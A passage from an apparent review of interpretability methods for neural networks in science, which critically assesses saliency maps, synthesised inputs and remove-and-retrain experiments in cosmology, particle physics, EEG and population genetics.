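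Roxlo and Reece started from many random inputs, adjusted each one to increase a chosen unit's value until it passed a threshold, and plotted where the searches ended. A variable that hardly affects the unit keeps roughly the distribution it started with, so a clear change in its distribution comes from the network rather than from correlations in the data. The plots often have sharp edges where the searches stopped at the threshold, but the unit's value usually keeps rising smoothly beyond them.

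They first studied stops much heavier than the top quark. For one hidden unit, the searches ended at events with a large missing momentum and two energetic leptons pointing away from it. They checked this in several ways:

- They replaced one variable at a time with a value drawn from the data. Five variables, all describing the leptons or the missing momentum, changed the unit's value by 0.11 to 0.41 standard deviations on average. The sixth most important changed it by only 0.02.
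- They fitted a crude formula, which they call a "caveman" variable, to the clusters in the plots. It reproduced the unit's behaviour reasonably well, even as a simple weighted sum of the five variables.
- They compared the unit with a complicated variable that physicists had designed for the same task. The normalised mutual information was 0.31, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other.
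- They returned to the simulated collisions and found that top-quark events rarely combine a large missing momentum with leptons pointing away from it. The pattern therefore helps to distinguish stops from top quarks.

The first two checks test the explanation against the network, and the last shows why the pattern would be useful. Together they are much stronger evidence than a plot alone, and they show how one might interpret an unlabelled summary statistic.

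Roxlo and Reece used selected events to test ideas that came from synthesis. For a lighter stop, the plots led them to suspect that the classifier gave higher scores to collisions in which the stops recoil from an extra jet. The simulated events with the most stop-like scores did tend to have a more energetic extra jet. However, the classifier did not appear to select on the jet's momentum directly, so the jet may be one of the correlated features Roxlo and Reece had warned about.

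The hardest case was a stop only slightly heavier than the top quark. The plots suggested that the classifier gave high scores to events with leptons on opposite sides of the detector and at roughly equal angles from the missing momentum. Physicists already knew that the angle between the leptons was useful, but Roxlo and Reece had not expected the missing momentum to matter in this way. The simulated events confirmed that stops were relatively common in such configurations. Another cluster in the plots had both leptons on the same side, at right angles to the missing momentum, but stops did not seem especially common there. The classifier may have used a subtler correlation with other variables, or the search may have reached inputs that no collision could produce. Roxlo and Reece acknowledge that nothing kept the search within physically possible events, and that this can make interpreting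 the plots "more an art than a science".

*Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (Truong, Makeig and Delorme, 2021) compares selection and synthesis on the same network, using brain recordings rather than simulation-based inference. The network predicts a person's sex from two seconds of electrical activity measured on the scalp, and it was correct for about 81% of recordings. Some of the highest-scoring recordings contained strong drifts, probably from eye movements, and did not look like ordinary brain activity. The team therefore summed the scores for each person and compared the 20 highest-scoring people in each group. Among correctly classified people, males and females differed at all frequencies, most of all near 10 Hz, in the alpha band.

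To synthesise inputs, the team penalised large values and rapid changes, shifted the input randomly during the search, and repeated the process 20 times for each sex. The male inputs had a clear peak at 7–8 Hz, at the top of the theta band, and the female inputs did not. Selection and synthesis thus highlighted different frequencies. Truong and colleagues suggest that alpha differences occur mainly in people who are easy to classify, while theta helps with difficult cases. Among the people whom the network misclassified, the largest differences were in theta and in a higher band. But the penalty on rapid changes may also have shifted the synthetic peak towards lower frequencies.

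The team checked their result by comparing average male and female recordings, which differed in both the theta and alpha bands. This confirms that theta carries information about sex, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on theta more than alpha. Saliency maps highlighted both bands in many recordings, so they didn't show this either. Filtering out one band at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

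## Studies that map which parts of the input matter

Computing saliency maps and attributions for a trained network doesn't require first searching for an extreme input. Cosmologists, geneticists and exoplanet researchers have published many of them. Most judged a map by whether it highlighted what they already expected to matter. This is a weak test, because a specialist can usually explain why almost any region would matter. A few teams also tested the attribution method itself, or changed the data and measured the effect.

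### A network that reads weak-lensing maps

Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, studied a convolutional network that gives point estimates of the density of matter and the strength of its clumping from convergence maps. The simulations covered 101 cosmologies (pairs of parameter values), with 512 maps for each. Each map has 512 × 512 pixels and covers 3.5 × 3.5 degrees of sky. One set of maps was free of noise, and the other included shape noise, the random error caused by variation in galaxies' shapes before lensing distorts them.

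Before drawing any saliency maps, the team checked whether the network had extracted information missing from standard statistics. They measured the power spectrum, the number of peaks of each height, and three Minkowski functionals, which describe the area, boundary length and connectedness of the regions above a given density. This gave 100 numbers per map. They then added the network's two outputs and recalculated the contours that enclose the plausible parameter values. The area inside the 68% contour shrank by 19% without noise and 18% with noise, and the area inside the 95% contour shrank by 19% and 22%, respectively.

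The network's advantage over any single statistic was larger. In noise-free maps, adding its outputs to the power spectrum alone shrank the 68% contour by 93%, and adding them to the best single statistic, the third Minkowski functional, shrank it by 38%. Standard statistics in combination therefore capture much, but not all, of the information the network extracts.

The network's outputs correlated only weakly with the individual statistics, with coefficients below 0.2 in absolute value without noise and below 0.4 with noise. The team calculated these coefficients separately within each cosmology, which excludes the correlation that any two good measures of clumping would show across cosmologies. The best linear combination of all 100 numbers reached correlations of only 0.34 and 0.45 with the two outputs without noise, and 0.60 and 0.62 with noise. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for about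 38% of the variation in that output. The rest could come from new features or from a nonlinear function of the same statistics.

### Choosing between seven attribution methods

The team applied seven attribution methods to the network. Two use the gradient directly. The other five pass a signal or a relevance score backwards from the output, layer by layer, using various rules. The results differed even on whether dense or empty regions mattered more.

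To choose between saliency methods, Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues randomised the network's weights, starting with the output layer and continuing until every layer was random. A method that produces much the same map for a random network can't be showing what the trained network learned.

| Method | What the map highlights | Correlation with the map from a fully randomised network |
|---|---|---|
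| Gradient | Low-density regions around local minima | −0.002 |
| Input times gradient | Low-density regions around local minima | −0.003 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | Nearly the same as input times gradient | −0.011 |
| Guided backpropagation | High-density regions | 0.152 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ rule | High-density regions | 0.463 |
| Deconvnet | Checkerboard patterns | −0.731 |
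| Deep Taylor decomposition | High-density regions | 0.882 |

Deep Taylor decomposition did worst, though researchers judging by plausibility might well have picked it, because cosmologists have counted density peaks for years. The team kept only the two gradient methods, because only their correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ε rule failed this test with a correlation of −0.011, which is significant only because a map has 262,144 pixels. Excluding it matters little, since in this network the ε rule becomes identical to input times gradient when ε is zero. The team left integrated gradients out of the full analysis because it needed so much computation, but found that it looked very similar on a small sample.

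### What a share of squared saliency measures

The team then squared the saliency of every pixel, added the squares for the two parameters, and calculated the share of the total that came from pixels of each density. In noise-free maps, pixels with negative convergence (less matter than average along the line of sight) accounted for 86% of the total for the gradient and 83% for input times gradient. The paper's abstract gives a range of 69–86%, but its results and conclusions give 83–86%.

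With shape noise, the share of the negative pixels fell to 13% for the gradient and 2% for input times gradient. Pixels more than three standard deviations above zero now held 36% and 68%, respectively. This shift is plausible, because noise hides a shallow void much more easily than a massive cluster. The correlations also support it, since the network's outputs followed the counts of high peaks more closely with noise.

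The 86% share partly reflects area and squaring, so it is not the fraction of the estimate that comes from voids. More than half the pixels in a noise-free map are negative, since a few dense clusters balance large areas that are slightly emptier than average. Negative pixels would therefore account for over half the total even if the network were equally sensitive everywhere. The team also plotted the mean squared saliency per pixel, which corrects for area, and the emptiest pixels still ranked highest. Squaring also exaggerates the difference in sensitivity. If negative pixels covered 60% of the map, gradients only about twice as large there as elsewhere would produce an 86% share, whereas summing absolute values instead of squares would give 75%.

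Squaring the contributions also removes the information about whether pixels reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose one region has 100 pixels whose contributions alternate between +1 and −1, and another has 10 pixels that each contribute +1. The first region adds nothing to the output and the second adds 10, but the first accounts for 91% of the sum of squares.

This could matter here because the team had smoothed every map over 1 arcminute, or about 2.4 pixels. Neighbouring pixels in such maps rise and fall together, but the gradient can still alternate between them, and the squared values include that alternation in full. Smoothing the saliency map with the same filter before squaring it would largely solve the problem. By the chain rule, the result is the gradient with respect to the unsmoothed map, whose pixels can vary more freely.

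Input times gradient is also biased towards extreme pixels. After squaring, a pixel at three standard deviations counts nine times as much as one at one standard deviation with the same gradient. This probably explains much of the gap between 36% and 68%. The 36% is still impressive, because so few pixels are that dense. If they made up 1% of the map, their typical gradient would have to be about 7.5 times that of the other pixels to account for 36%.

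### Retraining on part of a survey

Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, studied the same problem without saliency maps. They removed some of the information from simulated lensing maps, trained a new network on what remained, and measured how much less precisely it constrained the parameters. The simulations spanned 57 cosmologies. Each simulated survey covered 900 square degrees, with galaxies in four distance ranges, and the maps included shape noise.

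In one experiment, Aymerich and colleagues divided the pixels into the lowest-density 20%, the highest-density 20% and the 60% in between. The middle group gave the weakest constraints on its own, although it covers most of the sky. This agrees with the finding of Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues that extreme pixels matter most. But adding the middle group to either extreme improved the constraints considerably. Aymerich and colleagues suggest this is because the extremes alone form small, disconnected patches that lack the large-scale pattern.

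A further experiment supports this. A network given only the high-density regions and the Fourier amplitudes of the whole map did as well as one given the complete maps. The amplitudes contain the same information as the power spectrum. A saliency map scores each pixel separately, so it would not have shown that the high-density regions and the amplitudes complement each other.

The most informative structures were 8–12 Mpc/h across, or roughly 40–60 million light years. This size lies between the large scales, where density fluctuations grow in a simple way, and the small scales, where matter has collapsed into clumps. Shuffling all the pixels leaves only a histogram of their values, which gave constraints about as good as those from a power-spectrum analysis.

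The saliency maps for noise-free data favoured the emptiest regions, whereas the results from Aymerich and colleagues favoured dense ones. Aymerich and colleagues trained on noisy maps, however, so the fairer comparison is with the saliency maps for noisy data, which also favoured dense regions.

Retraining shows what information a new network can use, which may differ from what the original network used. If two features are redundant, removing either one makes little difference, even if the original network relied entirely on one of them. The form of the data also affects how well a network learns. Supplying the full Fourier transform of each map loses no information, yet it made the constraints significantly worse. Shuffling the order of the distance ranges also worsened the constraints more than adding the ranges together did, although adding them removes at least as much information.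 Some of the loss in the other experiments may therefore occur because the altered maps are harder to learn from. The team trained only one network per alteration because training required so much computing, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs. Lahiry and colleagues, whose maps come from hydrodynamic simulations, also retrained networks on altered data.

### Neanderthal and European haplotypes

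Adaptive introgression happens when a population acquires a gene variant by interbreeding with another population and natural selection then makes the variant common. In *Detecting adaptive introgression in human evolution using convolutional neural networks*, Gower, Iáñez Picazo and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect variants that Europeans acquired from Neanderthals in this way. They simulated each of three scenarios 100,000 times: no selection, selection on a mutation that arose in the European population, and adaptive introgression. When the classifier labelled a validation simulation as adaptive introgression, it was right 90.2% of the time.

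The input resembles a haplotype matrix turned on its side. Each column is a haplotype, each of the 256 rows is a short stretch of the genome, and each entry is the number of less common variants the haplotype carries in that stretch. The Neanderthal columns are on the left, followed by the European and then the African ones. Within each population, the haplotypes most similar to the Neanderthals come first.

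The team averaged the saliency maps of 300 matrices from each scenario. For adaptive introgression, the gradients were larger in the Neanderthal and European columns than in the African ones. For the other two scenarios, they were concentrated in the Neanderthal columns and the left-most European ones. A network that compares donor and recipient would produce gradients like these, and Korfmann, Gaggiotti and Fumagalli (2023), in *Deep Learning in Population Genetics*, describe the result as expected. The original study, which Fumagalli co-wrote, is more cautious and acknowledges that the maps allowed "only a posteriori reasoning". No experiment tested the interpretation, though a simple one would have been to swap the African haplotypes between simulations and measure the loss of accuracy.

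The averaged maps also contain regular vertical bands, and Gower and colleagues noticed that their spacing corresponds to the four-column width of the network's filters. No genetic process would make haplotypes matter more at regular intervals, especially since neighbouring columns hold similar haplotypes, but the bands can arise from the way the filters move across the input.

Each filter moves two columns at a time. A filter with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 along a row therefore multiplies each odd-numbered column by 0.1 in one position and 0.2 in another, and each even-numbered column by 0.4 and 0.3. If we ignore the network's nonlinear parts, the gradient alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the data contain. The second layer also moves two steps at a time over the first layer's output, which adds a pattern that repeats every four input columns. Averaging over 300 matrices makes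 the bands more conspicuous, because features of individual matrices blur while the bands stay in place. The network really is more sensitive to some columns than others, so the map describes its gradient correctly, but the bands come from the architecture and carry no information about introgression.

The gradients were also larger near the middle of the genomic window, where the selected mutation arises in the simulations. The neutral simulations showed the same pattern even though they have no such mutation, so the pattern is not clear evidence that the network responds to the mutation. The architecture may contribute here too. Seven layers reduce the 256 rows to two, and a row near the middle influences those two by more routes than a row near the end. If all the weights were equal, a row one eighth of the way along would have half the gradient of the middle row. Maps from an untrained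 network with the same design would show how much of the pattern this explains. The large gradients in the Neanderthal columns are more convincing because those columns are at the edge of the matrix, where there are the fewest routes.

Sorting the haplotypes creates another difficulty, because changing a variant in a Neanderthal changes how similar every other haplotype is to the Neanderthals and could therefore rearrange the columns. The gradient is computed with the order fixed, so it describes a change that the program preparing the data might never produce.

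### Six genomic features in CoalNN

*Inference of Coalescence Times and Variant Ages Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nait Saada, Tsangalidou and colleagues, 2023) presents CoalNN, which estimates how many generations ago two haplotypes last shared an ancestor at each site in the genome. Its input is six features per site rather than a large matrix. These include whether the two haplotypes differ there, whether both carry the mutated version, how common the rarer version is in the sample, and the genetic distance, which reflects the local recombination rate. Each row of its saliency map therefore corresponds to a quantity geneticists already understand.

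The team scored each feature by multiplying the absolute gradient by the feature's absolute value, taken after a normalisation layer had put the features on a common scale. The normalisation affects how the maps treat yes-or-no features. If the haplotypes differ at 10% of sites, for example, a difference becomes 3 and a match becomes −0.33. At the same gradient, a difference gets nine times the score of a match, even though a long run of matches indicates a recent common ancestor.

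For pairs whose common ancestor lived less than 200 generations ago, the feature that records differences mattered across long stretches of the genome, as expected if the pair had inherited a long shared segment. The feature that records shared mutations mattered mainly close to the site in question. For pairs whose common ancestor lived more than 100,000 generations ago, the average gradient for genetic distance was 46.2 in regions with a high recombination rate and 16.3 elsewhere.

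Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether CoalNN combines features as population-genetic theory predicts. Rare variants tend to be young, so two haplotypes that share one probably have a recent common ancestor. If they differ at a common variant, their ancestor is probably more distant. When the researchers raised the recorded frequency by 5 percentage points at sites where the haplotypes differed, leaving everything else unchanged, the estimated time to the common ancestor rose by an average of 181.5 generations at common variants. Lowering the frequency at sites where both haplotypes carried the mutation reduced the estimates at rare variants by 27.6 generations. Both effects are in the predicted direction and many times their standard errors, but they are small compared with the network's average error of about 8,400 generations.

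A third analysis tested whether a version of CoalNN trained on raw genotypes had learned to compute two functions, one marking where haplotypes differ and the other where they share a mutation. The outputs of its first group of layers correlated with these functions at −0.17 and −0.27. These correlations account for about 3% and 7% of the variance, so they are weak evidence that those layers compute either function.

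In the saliency maps for recent common ancestors, the gradients were also still above zero at the edges of the region the network can use. The team concluded that this region may be too short for the longest shared segments. They could test this by training a network that covers a longer region.

### Saliency maps of galaxy clusters

The DeepDream studies of cluster masses suggested that networks make little use of a cluster's core, and several later studies report the same from saliency maps. *The Importance of Being Interpretable* (2021) is the most relevant to learned summaries because it maps the gradient of a single learned number, which it calls the terse value. The gradient dips near cluster cores. *Estimating the triaxiality of massive clusters from 2D observables in MillenniumTNG* (2025) reports that a network trained to estimate cluster shapes also tends to rely little on cluster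 centres. Both papers support this interpretation by citing earlier work, including observational studies in which leaving out the core gave more consistent masses. The agreement is encouraging but not fully independent confirmation, because the studies used similar methods and their results were interpreted with the same expectation.

Other cluster studies also relied on expectations to interpret their maps. *Identifying Galaxy Cluster Mergers with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that gradients for merging clusters were larger further from the centre, where the smaller cluster would be expected, and treated this as a reason for confidence in the network. *A Deep Learning Approach to Infer Galaxy Cluster Masses* (2022) compared maps for clusters with accurate and inaccurate mass estimates, and suggested that "improper" maps might account for some of the errors. This comes close to judging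 the maps by the estimates they are supposed to explain.

*Dynamical mass inference of galaxy clusters with neural flows* (2020) used masks instead of gradients. It covered one part of the input at a time and recorded how the estimated mass changed, so its maps show effects on actual predictions. The paper suggests that the regions with little influence contain interlopers, galaxies that appear to belong to the cluster but do not. It describes this link only as plausible, although a simulator records which galaxies belong, and those records could be used to test it.

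*Benchmarks and Explanations for Deep Learning Estimates of X-ray Galaxy Cluster Masses* (2023) made much better use of the simulations by comparing the network's saliency map with the exact map of a simple estimator that only counts X-ray photons. The two were about equally sensitive near the edge of the cluster, but close to the centre, at 0.07 R500, the photon counter's saliency was about ten times the network's. "Ignores the core" therefore means that the network gives core pixels far less weight than a simple photon count would.

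The comparison was necessary because the map depends on the units of the input. The network received roughly the logarithm of each photon count, and its saliency hardly varied with distance from the centre inside the cluster. A gradient with respect to the photon count itself would be much smaller in the bright core, so the same network's map would show a deep dip there.

The study also tested whether the network discounts light from active galactic nuclei, bright sources powered by black holes, which contaminate the signal from the cluster's gas. The simulator records which source dominates each pixel, so the saliency maps could be checked against known contents. Pixels dominated by gas had about twice the median saliency of those dominated by active nuclei, although the latter received more than 13 times as many photons. This supports the idea that the network gives contaminated pixels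 less weight.

The medians given in the study imply that splitting the X-rays into three energy bands raised the saliency of active nuclei relative to gas by about 50%, from a ratio of about 0.48 for the single-band network to about 0.72 for the three-band one. The study reports a 50% decrease, so that claim is doubtful too.

A network whose saliency map agrees with physical expectations may still fail on other data. Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, trained a network to estimate cluster masses from gas profiles, and its saliency was close to zero in the inner regions, as in the earlier studies. On clusters from the training simulation, the network's scatter was 6.1%, compared with 7.4% for a standard formula. On clusters from a different simulation, the network's scatter was 7.5%, while the formula, recalibrated for that simulation, had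 a scatter of 5.4%. The two simulations differ in how gas in the outskirts relates to gas in the core, so a network that largely ignores the core can still depend on details of one simulation.

### Maps of hydrogen in the early universe

Neutral hydrogen emits and absorbs radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm. Maps of this signal can show how the first galaxies heated the surrounding gas and later ionised it, a process called reionisation. *Simulation-Based Inference of Reionization Parameters From 3D Tomographic 21 cm Lightcone Images* (2021) computed the gradients of the summaries used in its inference method and found that they were largest near the boundaries of ionised bubbles. These boundaries are a sensible place to look for information about reionisation, but a network that had learned little more than the strength of small-scale fluctuations might produce a similar map, because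 the gradient of that statistic is a copy of the data filtered to bring out edges. The study reports no test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

*Machine learning astrophysics from 21 cm lightcones* (2021) found that the gradients for each parameter were largest in the periods of cosmic history when that parameter should affect the signal. The study considers this correct but warns against drawing further conclusions from the maps, because a gradient describes the effect of changing each pixel independently of its neighbours. It suggests computing saliency for wavelets or groups of pixels instead.

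When a map is surprising, comparing it with expectations also cannot show whether it is correct. *Removing Astrophysics in 21 cm maps with Neural Networks* (2020) found the largest gradients in emptier regions, although its network was expected to focus on the dense regions that contain the sources of radiation. The paper concluded that the emptier regions hold most of the astrophysical information. The same pixels were highlighted whichever parameter the network was estimating, so the maps may instead mainly reflect early layers that all the outputs share. Masking the dense and empty regions in turn would help decide between these explanations.

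*Understanding the Impact of Semi-numeric Reionization Models when using CNNs* (2021) applied three networks to the same simulated image, obtained three different saliency maps, and inferred that the networks rely on different spatial features. This may be true, but networks trained on identical data from different starting weights can also have different gradients. Without maps from repeated training runs, one can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

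*Inferring Astrophysics and Dark Matter Properties from 21cm Tomography using Deep Learning* (2022) tested its saliency map rather than relying only on expectation. It found large gradients in two periods, when the gas began to heat up and when reionisation was ending. Leaving out the earlier period made its parameter estimates worse, which confirms that this part of the data is useful. The test is coarse because it removes a whole era rather than the particular features that the map highlights within it.

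### Spectra of exoplanet atmospheres

Astronomers study a distant planet's atmosphere by measuring how much light the planet blocks at each wavelength. A gas such as carbon dioxide absorbs across a band of wavelengths, so neighbouring wavelengths are strongly correlated. Changing only one of them produces a spectrum that no planet would have.

The program in *Peeking inside the Black Box* (2020) perturbs a random half of the wavelengths, then a quarter, and so on down to a single one, and compares each prediction with the original. Because the perturbed wavelengths are chosen at random, they don't follow the shape of an absorption band.

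*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) designs its perturbations using physical knowledge of how wavelengths vary together. The results matched the importance that physics predicts for each gas that the data could constrain. This is still a comparison with expectation, but it is a demanding one because it includes a match that would be hard to explain away after the fact. In the spectrum of the planet HAT-P-26 b, the predicted response reverses at the centre of the carbon dioxide band, because different combinations of atmospheric properties can produce the same spectrum there, and the perturbations reproduced this reversal.

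### Networks that output a posterior

Few saliency studies cover networks that output a whole posterior, and work on interpreting the summaries these networks learn is still early. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) mentions a proposal to train the summaries with an extra loss term and use the summaries to judge which input features matter.

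*Constraining reionization morphology and source properties with 21cm galaxy cross-correlation surveys* (2026) took the gradient of the log posterior density with respect to each entry of a power spectrum, and averaged its absolute value over the test data. What such a gradient measures depends on the parameter value at which one evaluates the density. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), it is

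∂ log q/∂x = (θ − m)/s² · ∂m/∂x + [(θ − m)²/s³ − 1/s] · ∂s/∂x

If θ equals the posterior mean, the first term vanishes, and the map shows only how the data affect the width of the posterior. If θ is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, the second term vanishes, and the map shows only how the data affect the estimate. Averaging over many simulations combines the two effects, so an entry could be important because it shifts the estimate or because it makes the estimate more certain.

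Oddly, the averaged map had large gradients in a masked part of the power spectrum, which contained no physical information. The researchers suggest that the network had to learn to recognise and disregard this region. But if the network disregarded those entries, changing them would have no effect and their gradients would be zero.

A simpler explanation is possible if the mask gives these entries the same value in every simulation. The training data then don't determine the gradients for these entries, just as they don't for the entries of a binary table. In a fully connected first layer, a weight attached to an entry that is always zero receives no updates from the data, so it keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. That leftover value makes the entry look important in the saliency map. Retraining the network from different starting weights would be an easy check,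 because gradients left over from the starting values would change from run to run.

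## Experiments that alter the data and measure the effect

A saliency map estimates how a network's output would respond if part of the data changed slightly. Researchers can also make a real change and measure the response. They can alter the input to a trained network (a fixed-network experiment), which tests what that network relies on, or alter all the training data and train a new network (a retraining experiment), which tests what information the altered data still hold. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly says that the fixed-network test measures a particular model, while retraining indicates the key features of the dataset.

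If the network is kept fixed, the altered data may fall outside its training distribution, so its output can change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the alteration removed no useful information. Retraining on the altered data avoids this problem, but the experiment then tests a different network from the one being explained.

### The same change with and without retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right about 76.7% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. So about 13 points of the 76-point drop came from lost information, and the rest came from showing the original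 network images unlike any it had trained on.

They also ran a test on artificial data, and it is worth working through because both designs turn out to be right. Each example has 16 measurements:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The task is to predict whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four measurements contain the signal z. All 16 contain η, a much stronger disturbance, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the 12 measurements without any signal. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 had been removed.

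Hooker and colleagues take this as a failure of the fixed-model test because it makes useless measurements look important, but the fitted model does use those measurements. They record the disturbance, and least squares gives them weights that subtract it from the four signal measurements. Without them, the disturbance no longer cancels. A retrained model can cancel it using the four signal measurements alone, so removing the others loses almost no information. The fixed-model test is therefore the better way to find out what the original model depends on.

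### Remove-and-retrain and its critics

Hooker and colleagues used the retraining design to build a benchmark for attribution methods. They ranked the pixels of every image by attribution, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch at each level. Accuracy should fall quickly if the attribution method is good. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking on any of three photograph datasets, and often did worse. Two methods that compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients across the copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

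They acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. Later work found more serious problems.

The pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, the program blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to use the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, so the method gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak by training networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On small colour photographs, some of these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

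Their remedy is to fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings of eight attribution methods from fixed and retrained networks had a correlation of 0.15 with a constant fill and 0.84 with the new fill. Much of the disagreement between the two designs therefore came from the constant fill, at least for photographs, where neighbouring pixels predict a missing one well.

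The shape of a mask affects the accuracy of retrained networks even when the mask contains no information about the original network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours. Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more compact. It can't add information about the network, yet it improved the benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with the fill-in method of Rong and colleagues.

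This may account for some of the poor scores of integrated gradients, whose maps tend to be speckled. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed. Such a result is weak evidence that the original network ignored those pixels.

### Cutting scales and densities from cosmic maps

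Lahiry and colleagues combined attribution maps with retraining. Their data come from CAMELS, a set of simulations that vary two cosmological parameters (the density of matter and the strength of its clumping) and four parameters for the effects of supernovae and black holes on gas. They used 15,000 noise-free maps of total matter, each 256 × 256 pixels and about 120 million light years across. They scored the estimates by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. With complete maps, R² was close to 1 for both cosmological parameters.

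The attribution methods did not agree on the complete maps. For the matter density, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP both highlighted deep voids and clusters. Thick filaments scored fairly high and thin ones low. For clumping, dense regions scored slightly higher than empty ones. The plain saliency maps were noisy and less conclusive, which the team explained by saturation and the local nature of gradients. They used integrated gradients from then on.

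Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the baseline is close to a typical pixel, both methods also favour extreme pixels, as input times gradient does. Voids and clusters contain the most extreme pixels in these maps, so this bias may have produced part of the pattern.

The team then retrained the network on maps without fine detail. They described each map as a sum of waves and removed every wave with a frequency k above some limit. R² rose steeply as the limit increased to about k = 20 h/Mpc, which corresponds to structures about 0.3 Mpc/h (1.5 million light years) across, and improved only slightly beyond that. The pixel grid can hold waves up to about 32 h/Mpc along each axis, so a limit of 20 discards roughly 70% of the waves. Performance fell by only about 10% with a limit of 10, which discards over 90% of them.

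This is useful because supernovae and black holes disturb the smallest scales most, and simulators model these effects poorly. An analyst could discard those scales with little loss. The original network may still have used them, though, and feeding it the filtered maps would have tested this.

For the density cuts, the team replaced every pixel below or above a threshold with random noise and trained a new network each time.

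| Pixels replaced with noise | R² of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Below about ¼ of the average density | Close to 1 |
| Below about 2 times the average | About 10% lower |
| Below about 5 times the average | About 0.8 for matter density, 0.6 for clumping |
| Above about ½ of the average | Almost no loss |
| Above about ¼ of the average | About 10% lower |
| Above about ⅒ of the average | Much lower |

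These figures only partly support the attribution maps. They confirm that both dense and empty regions contain information about the parameters. When the team compared equal numbers of pixels from each, the dense pixels were at least as informative, especially about clumping, which fits their slightly higher attributions. But the maps also highlighted the deepest voids and the clusters, and a new network could do almost as well without either, so the information in them is evidently available elsewhere too. It remains unclear whether the original network took it from the highlighted pixels.

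The noise also reveals information, much as the blank patches do in photographs. When noise replaces everything above half the average density, the map still shows the outline of every filament and cluster. Even the fraction of noisy pixels is informative, since cosmologists use the area above a density threshold as a summary statistic. Lahiry and colleagues recognise that a network could use the noisy patches to locate dense structures. This possibility makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the network can learn the parameters from underdense regions alone.

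Their control experiment has the same difficulty. They replaced an equal number of randomly chosen pixels, using maps from gravity-only simulations, and the estimates were worse than after cutting the low densities. They infer that the network learns from coherent structures. But unlike a random mask, a density cut reveals where the dense regions are. A mask from an unrelated map would be a fairer control, because its patches would be just as coherent but wouldn't reveal the locations of those regions.

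The control did show how much retraining can change which features a network uses. Integrated gradients for the networks trained on randomly damaged maps highlighted voids instead of filaments and clusters, probably because scattered noise destroys fine structure first.

The team also applied the trained networks, unchanged, to a kind of simulation they had not trained on. Networks trained with gas physics worked well on gravity-only maps after the high densities had been cut, with R² of about 0.9 or more. Networks trained on gravity-only maps still estimated the matter density well on maps with gas physics, but their R² for clumping dropped close to zero. They apparently relied on small-scale clumping, which supernovae and black holes reduce, and responded to the reduction as if it came from a different cosmology.

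Transfer between the simulations was less consistent when the team cut the low densities instead. They attribute this to a strong effect of gas physics in voids. However, this cut removes the voids and keeps the dense regions, so gas physics in the dense regions is a more natural explanation. That would also fit their advice to discard high densities for robust results.

### Shuffling haplotype matrices

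In *ConfuseNN*, Tran, Castellano and Gutenkunst (2025) leave the trained network unchanged and apply five increasingly destructive shuffles to the haplotype matrices in the test data. Each shuffle removes a signal that geneticists already know and measure. Shuffling suits these matrices better than adding noise or blank patches, because their entries must be 0 or 1 and their columns must vary. *Interpreting Supervised Machine Learning Inferences in Population Genomics Using Haplotype Matrix Permutations* (2025) describes the method further.

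Some networks need matrices of a fixed width, so programs pad narrower ones with columns of zeros. The edge of the padding then reveals the number of variable sites, and the last shuffle hides that number.

| Shuffle | Signal destroyed | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder whole columns | Order of sites along the chromosome | Frequency of each variant; which chromosomes are identical |
| Also shuffle entries within each column | Haplotypes and correlations between sites | Frequency of each variant |
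| Shuffle all entries | Spread of variant frequencies | Number of sites; total number of ones |
| Group all the ones together | Typical variant frequency | Number of sites; total number of ones |
| Group them so that zeros merge with the padding | Number of sites | Total number of ones |

Tran and colleagues applied the shuffles to three published networks, and each responded differently.

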